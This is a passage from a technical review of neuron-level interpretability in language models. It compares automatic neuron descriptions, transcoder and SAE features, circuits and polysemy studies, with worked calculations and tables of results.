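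In many of the mistakes, the neuron fires on only some members of the category in its description. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as "color-related words", fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". A neuron for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

A high correlation can hide such errors because the scoring passages rarely contain them. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. Yet the five top passages all contain "2000", and only the five random ones could expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

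1 − 0.999^5 = 0.5%

so the description would almost always get a perfect score.

The F1 of 0.56 also has weaknesses. It counts any activation above zero as "on", although the descriptions concern strong activations, so weak stray activity lowers recall. It also gives rare words on GPT-3.5's list the same weight as common ones, so a neuron that responds to the ten most frequent colour words might follow its description almost perfectly in ordinary text and still fail on half the list. The near-zero correlation between F1 and the original score (−0.1) does not show that the score is useless in general, since every neuron in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1.

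Even so, the errors matter to anyone relying on a description, and they show how vague wording makes a neuron seem better understood than it is. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and such wording is ambiguous. For example, "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a more exact language, such as a programming language, as the researchers who fitted programs to attention heads later did.

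In their second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the second sentence into the first should make the model answer "2001". They applied this test to groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verb tense and capital cities.

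Changing a group of neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept affected the model's answers about as much as changing a randomly chosen group, except in the number tasks, where the effect was somewhat larger. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer.

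This is stronger evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit than against the descriptions themselves. A neuron can fit its description and still have little effect because other neurons carry the same information, as may be true of the French neuron in the larger Pythia model. OpenAI had also said from the start that its method describes a neuron as a function of the input text and leaves out the neuron's effect on later layers.

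Another result suggests that information is spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a description applied, using the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to it. With one neuron the F1 was 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons it was 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. A probe therefore needs very few neurons to recover most of these concepts, and with 16 neurons the choice of neurons makes little difference.

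### Random weights and repeated words

A good description might also reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Researchers tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features got automatic scores surprisingly close to those of features from a fully trained model. This is plausibly because even a random transformer turns each token into a distinctive vector, so a feature can respond to a single word and have an accurate, short description.

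The description of such a feature isn't wrong, but the result undermines the inference from "this unit has a high score" to "the model learned this concept". The result concerns SAE features, so it doesn't show that the raw neurons of a random network would score as well as those of GPT-2 or Llama. Scoring every neuron in a copy of each model with random weights would settle that and give the published averages a baseline.

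Words with several meanings can also distort measurements of how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about lending and about rivers may simply respond to the word, and so have a very short description, but standard metrics count two unrelated concepts.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two possibilities by comparing neuron activations on pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They used 407 words with several senses. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they expressed the same meaning with different words. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

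They expressed the gap as a fraction of the full range:

R_lex = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both shared − neither shared)

A positive value means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as expected if the model gradually determines which sense of the word applies.

Unlike the previous objections, this one implies that the count of polysemantic neurons is too high and that some neurons have simpler descriptions than the metrics suggest. Its effect on the count seems modest. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers, changed category. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. The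 correction also requires labelled word senses, so nobody can yet apply it to ordinary text.

Ait Hou and Hwa's definition of a word detector may be too broad. They call a unit sense-blind if its activation differs little between two senses of a word. One SAE feature that qualifies responds similarly to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say that it encodes word form, but a feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs hardly identifies any particular word. The feature may fit neither this simpler explanation nor its published automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

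### Running a layer from its descriptions

If written descriptions capture what matters about a layer, a model should keep working when the layer's activations are derived from the descriptions instead of calculated as usual. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this on one MLP layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

They first replaced the layer with a transcoder that has 32,768 units, of which 32 are active on any token. These units were sparser than the original neurons, but the replacement alone made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a Pythia model trained on 25% of the data. An automatic pipeline then wrote a one-sentence description of each unit. For each token, Llama 3 8B used the preceding text and each description in turn to predict how active that unit should be. The predicted activations then went into the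 rest of the Pythia model. Testing 10,000 contexts took about 327 million predictions.

With all the units simulated, the model performed about as well as a Pythia model trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero did about as much damage. Replacing only some of the units didn't help much. Even when Paulo and Belrose started with the best-described units, simulating them was only slightly better than setting them to zero, and simulating randomly chosen units was worse.

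The main problem was false positives. The simulator's specificity, the share of inactive units it correctly predicts to be inactive, averaged around 80%. Since 32,736 units should be inactive on each token, a 20% error rate turns on about 6,500 of them by mistake. Paulo and Belrose point out that even a specificity of 99% would produce about ten times as many active units as there should be.

They don't give an exact pass mark, but the arithmetic gives a rough one. The table assumes the simulator also identifies all 32 units that should be active.

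| Specificity | Units wrongly active per token | Share of active units that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

So a description would have to rule out about 999 of every 1,000 "off" examples for half of its "on" predictions to be correct, and about 9,999 of every 10,000 for nine-tenths to be correct. As in Othello, scores on samples with equal numbers of "on" and "off" examples can hide this problem.

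The results above already include a correction for false alarms. Paulo and Belrose rescaled each unit's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations, which set most of the false alarms to zero, along with many correct predictions. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

The units may have good descriptions despite this failure. Each description was a single sentence, and the simulator was a fairly small model that may have misread some of them. The correction was also imprecise because the researchers could make only 10,000 predictions per unit. When they matched the predictions to the real activations on the test texts, the rewritten model did beat the zeroed one, but this used information that wouldn't normally be available. They expect more data to help and suggest writing descriptions that contrast very similar units. The experiment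 does show that plausible one-sentence descriptions of a layer's units can still fall far short of what is needed to run the layer.

### Changing the activation function

The share of describable neurons also depends on how developers build the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

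SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax, the formula that attention heads use to turn scores into weights, gives most of the weight to the largest inputs. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its softmax weight therefore leaves a strong signal in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged. It shrinks a signal spread evenly over four neurons from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should make the model more likely to give a feature its own neuron.

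Three raters judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. The models predicted text about equally well. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. One rater passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the others passed about 40%.

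The 35% for ordinary transformers is more than fifty times the share of GPT-2 neurons that scored at least 0.8. Much of the difference must come from the tests. A person who finds one theme in a neuron's strongest activations doesn't have to predict how strong each one is, or check that the theme never appears while the neuron is off. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure for a similar reason. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

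SoLU may also hide some features rather than separate them. On its own, it made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after it, which scales the layer's activations back up when they are all small. SoLU shrinks the activations of a feature spread thinly over many neurons, but the normalisation can restore them. The neurons that a rater can describe therefore become easier to describe, while the rest may become harder. OpenAI also found that changing the activation function raised its automatic scores, so the evidence for easier descriptions doesn't come only from human raters.

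### What happens in larger models

In the SoLU study, the share of ordinary neurons that passed stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, whereas the GPT-4 scores fell with model size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to reconcile such findings. The team looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons, extending 2024 work in which Wes Gurnee and others compared small GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights.

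Dravid and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart. Across four families of language models, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N as

R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

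Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but because α is below 1, these make up a smaller share of all neurons. A 50-fold increase in model size, from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, multiplies their number by about 7 to 15 and divides their share by about 3 to 7. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, so this measure distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which automatic scores for SAE features do poorly.

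The Rosetta neurons also seem to become more specialised. In the Pythia models, their output weights increasingly favour a small set of tokens as the models grow, while the average for the other neurons stays low. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own. If the importance of the feature ranked r falls as r^(−β), the best allocation gives

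number of cleanly represented features ∝ N^(1/β)

In a larger network, more features then have clean neurons and the existing clean neurons become cleaner, but the remaining neurons mix a growing number of less important features. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but this match isn't strong support because β can be chosen to fit. The prediction that the contrast between the two groups grows with network size is more informative.

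Dravid and colleagues showed how selective a matched, or Rosetta, neuron can be by using one in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and took the top ones, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript reached only 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly. The researchers chose this pair as a case study, so it doesn't show how often a Rosetta neuron is this precise.

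Rosetta neurons are also not the same group as the neurons with compact descriptions. Two models could share a neuron that responds to a complicated mixture, and a neuron found in only one model could follow a simple rule. The evidence from output weights concerns which tokens a neuron promotes, not when it is active. If the two groups do largely overlap, the number of describable neurons would rise with model size but their share would fall, so a random sample of a few dozen neurons would contain fewer of them in larger models.

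## Single neurons compared with learned features

In recent years most interpretability researchers have treated learned features, rather than neurons, as the right unit to study, because superposition makes neurons polysemantic and an SAE or a transcoder might separate the mixed features. Much of the evidence for this view comes from automatic description scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite two 2025 papers by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that learned features score higher than neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, which Shabalin co-wrote, found that transcoder features score higher than SAE features.

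Part of this advantage may come from the number of units. One published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 features for a layer with 10,240 neurons. A feature can therefore respond to something much narrower than a neuron, and a narrow condition is usually easier to describe. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature, since SAE features from a transformer with random weights score nearly as well.

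In 2025, Mengyu Ye and colleagues questioned the gap in scores. They treated neurons as SAE features, counting each one as active only above a threshold. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, these thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. Ye and colleagues claim slightly less in their title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Two studies from 2026 examine which units the model's own computation depends on.

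### A circuit of about 200 neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a given task without the rest. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

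To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and recalculated m. They then did the opposite, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. If m₀ is the value of m when every unit is at its average, the two scores are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

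A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose m is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.8 with only the circuit, and 1.2 without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect. They paired each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. For each unit, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two sentences by the slope of m, which is how much m changes per unit of activation. The slope varies because the model isn't linear, so they averaged it over ten points between the two activations, using a common method called integrated gradients.

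Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which calculates the slope only once, in a linear approximation of the model. It holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the curved part of Swish constant at their values for that sentence. It also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two numbers, as a gated neuron does. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its slope gives 6 both times, a total of 12. Halving the slopes brings the total back to 6. Arora and colleagues use the approximation only to rank the units, and they test faithfulness and completeness on the real model.

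With integrated gradients, neuron activations had a hundredfold advantage over MLP-output coordinates but still gave somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Using RelP instead closed that gap and produced a nearly perfect circuit of about 200 neurons. Earlier comparisons used MLP-output coordinates as neurons, so part of SAEs' apparent advantage came from a poor baseline.

These 200 neurons are about 0.04% of Llama's total. But the averages of the other neurons still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The list of connections is also longer than the list of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

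Their second task uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Llama could answer by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on this example. Using Transluce's automatic descriptions, they picked by hand 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent role across 50 such questions. For most of these questions, changing that neuron's activation alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

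This is good evidence that some single neurons have describable functions, but it doesn't show how many do, because the 23 neurons are only 9% of those traced and were chosen for their meaningful descriptions. Even some of these descriptions fit their groups loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described by words ending in "un".

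### Why the neurons in a small circuit can be hard to describe

RelP ranks neurons by their effect on one task, regardless of what else they respond to. For example, a neuron might be active for plural subjects and also for chemical formulas, lines of poetry and dates. If the test sentences contain none of the other three, the neuron will seem to detect only plural subjects. On ordinary text, the description "the subject is plural" might predict very little of its activation.

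A small circuit can also consist entirely of weak signals. Suppose that n neurons each carry the same fact with independent noise, and that the fact predicts a share r of the variance in each one. The share of the variance that the fact predicts in their sum is

R² = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.04, every neuron would fail any reasonable test for that fact. Yet with 200 neurons, R² is 8/8.96 = 0.89, so a later layer that adds up their outputs gets a clear signal. Real neurons share some noise, which would lower R². The circuit scores for 200 such neurons could still be excellent, because faithfulness and completeness depend on the group's combined effect.

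Conversely, a task might need thousands of neurons that each have a one-line description, if each neuron covers a different small case, like the many rules for parts of the Othello board. A circuit's size therefore doesn't determine whether its neurons have short descriptions. A direct way to relate the two would be to score descriptions of the 200 agreement neurons on ordinary text.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

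Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that graphs of a model's computation drawn with transcoder features often contained units that looked just like neurons. They compared the weights of features and neurons to find out how often this happens. A transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction in the layer's input that activates it, and a decoder, the vector it adds to the output. In a neuron, v corresponds to the decoder, but it is less obvious what corresponds to the encoder, because a gated neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u.

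When g · x is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, and the neuron's activation is roughly

a ≈ (g · x) × (u · x) = ¼ × [((u + g) · x)² − ((u − g) · x)²]

An input along u + g therefore makes the activation strongly positive, and an input along u − g, with the sign chosen so that g · x is positive, makes it strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski use these two directions as the encoders for the neuron's positive and negative sides.

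They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and use a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. In a space with 2,560 dimensions, like the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size, so chance can't produce such matches. In most of the 13 transcoders they studied, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, although the best threshold varies between transcoders.

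For the one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures of 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of activations come from a single layer, two-thirds of the way through, with a threshold of 0.6. The table compares this layer with the average over the second half of each model at the stricter threshold of 0.7. The second column shows the number of neurons in a layer, counting each sign separately, as a share of the 262,144 features in the dictionary.

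| Gemma 3 model | Neurons relative to dictionary | Share of dictionary, one layer at 0.6 | Share of activations, one layer at 0.6 | Share of dictionary, late average at 0.7 | Share of active features, late average at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

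In the late-layer averages, neuron features' share of activations does not grow steadily with model size, although the single-layer figures suggest growth. Their share of the dictionary does rise, but it stays close to the second column, as expected if most neurons get about one feature per sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski also attribute the rise to larger Gemma models having more neurons per layer while the dictionary stays the same size.

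In late layers, neuron features make up on average more than half of all active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. The average is only 14% for the Qwen 3 1.7B transcoder, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider weak, and 25% for the Llama 3.2 1B transcoder. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. "Many transcoder features are neurons" is therefore a fair summary for the late layers of most of these models, but the share depends on the transcoder as well as the language model.

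A neuron's activation also predicts well when its neuron feature is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this by AUC, the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature is active than on a random token where it isn't. The median AUC was at least 0.977, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the features are active only about a third as often as their neurons. Together, these results suggest that a neuron feature mostly picks out its neuron's stronger activations.

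### Features that survive a second training run

If a learned feature reflects something in the language model, a second transcoder trained on the same layer should learn it too. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder.

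Their first type of transcoder, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 were stable, meaning they would appear again in a second run, and 7,600 of these (78%) were neuron features. With a million features, about 30 times as many, the number of stable ones little more than doubled to 22,000, and 10,500 of these (48%) were neuron features.

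The result was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no single neuron, even if every neuron feature was stable. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The body of the paper notes the large stable group but does not explain it.

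The instability of TopK features may also reflect training more than the language model. Many of the features that don't match neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48 between start and finish. For features that match neurons, the median was close to zero. A feature that keeps much of its random starting direction will come out differently in a run with a different start. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features in use had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

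When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders in the directions of the neurons, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. A dictionary's contents therefore depend partly on choices unrelated to the language model, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of the model's features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's other argument for neuron features, which doesn't depend on a second run, compares how the real MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. A matrix called the Jacobian describes this response, and the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the contributions from its active features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. These tests used published JumpReLU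 transcoders, so in this type, features that match no neuron can be stable and still explain little about how the layer responds to small changes. They didn't test larger changes, which could give different results.

### Matching the layer or matching the model

A substitute for an MLP layer can be judged by how accurately it reconstructs the layer's output or by how little it changes the whole model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure reconstruction error with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 − R². They measure the change in predictions with KL divergence, which reflects how far the next-token probabilities move. Lower is better for both.

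FVU and KL divergence can disagree because later layers don't use every direction in the output equally. If a substitute gets two directions wrong by the same amount, FVU counts both errors equally, even if later layers don't use one of the directions and only the other error affects the predictions. The two measures disagree slightly about two of the TopK transcoders. The one with the usual random start had the lower FVU (0.195 against 0.209), but the one that started from neuron directions had the lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29).

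Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the neurons themselves by keeping only the strongest activations on each token, usually between 32 and 128, and setting the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, its FVU was initially above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. After they trained a linear map to correct the layer's output, the substitute had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had a much higher FVU. They found lower KL divergence for the corrected neurons in other models too.

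They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained directly for low KL divergence, whereas the published transcoders apparently were not adjusted this way. A fairer test would train the same map on each transcoder's output. Even so, a linear map can only transform the strongest neurons' output, so these neurons must carry much of the information that the later layers need.

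In another comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski traced computations on 30 ordinary prompts. They found that graphs built from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the computation than graphs built from the same number of neurons, but graphs built from their own TopK transcoders did not. Finding small neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that neuron circuits will be equally complete for text in general.

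### Word pairs that no neuron detects

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons were, on average, at least as good as transcoder features at detecting particular concepts in every model they tested. They compared the two on 113 classification tasks, which cover topics such as sentiment, code and toxic language. For each task, they chose the neuron and the feature that seemed most informative and used each alone as a classifier.

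The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently about pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski made 1,500 more tasks from pairs such as "social security" and "public health". Each task includes text with only one of the two words, so a unit that only detects "security" gets many cases wrong. In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for a single transcoder feature. Eight neurons together reached 0.991.

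A high AUC doesn't mean the unit represents the word pair, because the pair may be only one of many things that activate it. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. This is the clearest case in which learned features have short descriptions that no single neuron has. It matches the earlier example of three neurons that jointly detect "social security".

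A transcoder's pass rate on this check depends heavily on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% with one trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, compared with 0.6% for the model's own neurons. The number of neurons may also matter. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and only a few of them process any one token. The best neurons in these MLPs passed the check for 20.1% of word pairs. If this holds for other mixture-of-experts models, future models could have many more neurons with narrow meanings than the models in these studies.

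Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the models represent the word pairs that transcoders detect. A separate feature for any common pair helps a transcoder reconstruct the output, even if the language model never treats the pair as a unit. To show that the model does treat it as a unit, an experimenter would have to change the pattern across the eight neurons and see whether the predictions for that pair change.

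### Clear when strong, mixed when weak

The most important comparison for the share of describable neurons comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two units a new excerpt belonged to. This is easy if each unit has a coherent theme. Guessing would be right half the time.

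The neurons did about as well as the transcoder features when only the excerpts with the highest activations were used. They did noticeably worse than the features when each unit's excerpts were sorted by activation and divided into ten equal groups, with one excerpt taken from each. The neurons also did worse when weaker activations counted as active.

The ten strongest examples show a tiny part of what a neuron does. If 64 of the 10,240 neurons in a layer count as active on each token, an average neuron is active on 0.6% of tokens. That is about 62,500 times in this experiment's 10 million tokens, or about 31,000 for each sign. A person or language model that reads the ten strongest examples has therefore seen about one in 3,000 of the cases the description is meant to cover.

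How much the weaker cases matter depends on how one counts them. Over a million tokens of text, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 10 on 1,000 tokens, all of them in apologies, 2 on 24,000 unrelated tokens, and zero on the rest.

| Measure | Share that belongs to apologies |
|---|---|
| Ten strongest examples | 100% |
| Tokens on which the neuron is active | 4% |
| Total activation | 17% |
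| Total squared activation | 51% |

The description "apologies" looks perfect in the strongest examples, but over all the text its R² is about 0.51, below the 0.7 cutoff that Singh and colleagues used in Othello. If we count the neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, the description has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. Raising the threshold to a tenth of the neuron's maximum activation changes nothing, because an activation of 2 is still above it. With a threshold at half the maximum, F1 rises to 1.

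This explains much of the disagreement about neurons. Tests that rely on the strongest activations find many coherent neurons, while tests that cover the whole range find far fewer, and both results can be correct for the same neuron. The same pattern also suggests why neuron features score better than the neurons they copy. A transcoder feature that is active a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron is strongly active, leaves out the activity that is hardest to describe. Comparing the feature with a neuron thresholded to be active equally often would show whether the transcoder adds anything beyond a threshold. Ye and colleagues' result suggests that the threshold accounts for much of the difference.

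It is unclear whether researchers can ignore the weaker activations. The low KL divergence of the pruned neurons suggests that the strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions, at least once the linear map has corrected the output. But pruning still changes the predictions, and many small activations could add up to a useful signal even if each one looks like noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only the strong activations in detail and suspect that the weak ones may be just as interpretable.

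The test is also fairly lenient. Two units chosen from a whole layer usually respond to very different text, so a vague theme such as "computer code" may be enough to tell them apart. Success shows that a unit's excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble another unit's, but not that a short description would predict when the unit is active.

### Is a mixed neuron a short list of meanings?

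A polysemantic neuron could still have a compact description if its meanings form a short list, such as "apologies, or lines of Python that begin with a comment". Three studies from 2026 split neurons into parts like these.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe the excerpts that most activate each neuron and break the descriptions into single conditions. A clustering program grouped conditions with similar wording, and the researchers treated each group as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrote the description of each meaning up to five times, using the same kind of correlation score as Bills and colleagues for feedback.

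The next table gives the range across the four layers tested in each model. The last column gives the calculated value for a neuron with that many meanings, assuming they are equally common, equally strong and each perfectly described.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Expected score for one perfect part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
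| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.64 to 0.66 |

The last column is calculated for a neuron with n equal and rarely active parts, where a description that perfectly predicts one part has a correlation of about 1/√n with the whole neuron. With four parts, that is 0.5, even though the four descriptions together would predict the neuron exactly. The scores after rewriting are close to this column, so they could come from good descriptions of separate parts or from mediocre descriptions of the whole neuron. The paper defines each description's score on the excerpts for its own meaning, but doesn't make clear whether the experiments separated the test excerpts this way. Scoring the descriptions together would show how much of the neuron they predict.

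The number of meanings is just as uncertain, because it counts groups of similar sentences. One Llama neuron has six meanings by this count, including the symbol "#" in Python comments, the beginning of a line of comments, faulty code and incomplete code. A person might call these one or two meanings. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than the rest. Their numerical comparison of descriptions before and after rewriting shows that feedback helps by 0.05 to 0.10, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

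In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's weights instead of its descriptions, testing mainly on DINOv2, a vision model. For each neuron, they collected the image regions that activate it most and calculated how much each input from the previous layer contributed to each activation. If a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, the contributions should come from different inputs for each. A clustering program grouped the regions by these contributions, and each group became a subunit. Each input weight goes to the subunit that depends on it most, or is shared if no subunit clearly depends on it more than the others.

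The weights of the subunits always add up to the original weights. Suppose a unit has input weights (3, 2, 1), and one subunit gets (3, 0, 0.5) and the other (0, 2, 0.5). For the input (1, 0, 2), the subunits produce 4 and 1, which add up to the original unit's value of 5 before the nonlinear function. Any other split of the weights would also give the exact total. For example, (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) produce 3 and 2. An exact sum guarantees that the model still works, but it isn't evidence that the parts are meaningful.

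The better evidence is a score for how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all the test images, including those that activate it weakly. This score rose from 10.5 for the original units to 34.1 for the subunits, slightly above the best SAE at 33.0. The similarity score for the most activating images rose from 36.2 to 64.9. Bağcı and colleagues show one unit that splits into two parts and another that splits into four. The subunits are clearly easier to describe than the original units across the full range of activation, although a single concept still leaves much of their activity unpredicted. In a language model, a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so splitting its weights in this way would not by itself split its activation into a simple sum.

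Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to divide each neuron's activations into parts according to which other neurons were active at the same time. They took 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, collected up to 4,096 strong activations of each, and sorted these activations into 16 clusters. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell which of two clusters a new excerpt came from 93% of the time. Given only examples for the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, it was still right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

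A neuron's strong activations fall into recognisable groups, and a few other neurons often indicate which group applies. However, the number 16 was a setting, and the test would probably also succeed if it split a single meaning into several narrower ones. The test measures whether the groups differ, not whether they predict how active the neuron is. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention that some activations don't seem to belong to any group.

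One of their examples shows how mixed neurons can produce a clear meaning together. They asked Gemma to translate the Russian word for "red", which activates three neurons in layer 22. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "display" and "visible". Neuron 7405 responds to many colours. Neuron 10102 responds to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". The only word that clearly fits all three is "red". A TopK transcoder had a feature whose strongest examples were all "red", and its decoder was approximately

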